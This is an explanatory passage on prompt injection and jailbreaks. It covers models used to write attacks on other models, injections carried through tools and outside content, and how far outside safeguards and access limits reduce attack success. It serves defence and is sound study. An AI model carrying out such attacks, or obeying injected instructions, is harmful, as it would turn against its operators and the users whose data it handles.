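Attackers can also use a capable model to help write their attacks. Wei and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and Claude for parts of some attacks, and they expect an arms race in which attackers use models to defeat the models' own safeguards. They argue that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter may be unable to decode a disguised request that the model can.

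The 2026 system cards show improvement, but they don't separate better understanding from more training against injection, since both can change between models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed straight into the chat rarely worked, while those arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. This suggests that the remaining difficulty lies in handling outside content, which an agent can't simply ignore because reading it is usually part of the job.

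Safeguards outside the model help only partly. They cut the share of attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface that succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, and VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. An operator can also limit what a successful attack can obtain. A medical assistant that can open only the current patient's file cannot disclose anyone else's, however capable the model is and whoever is giving it instructions.
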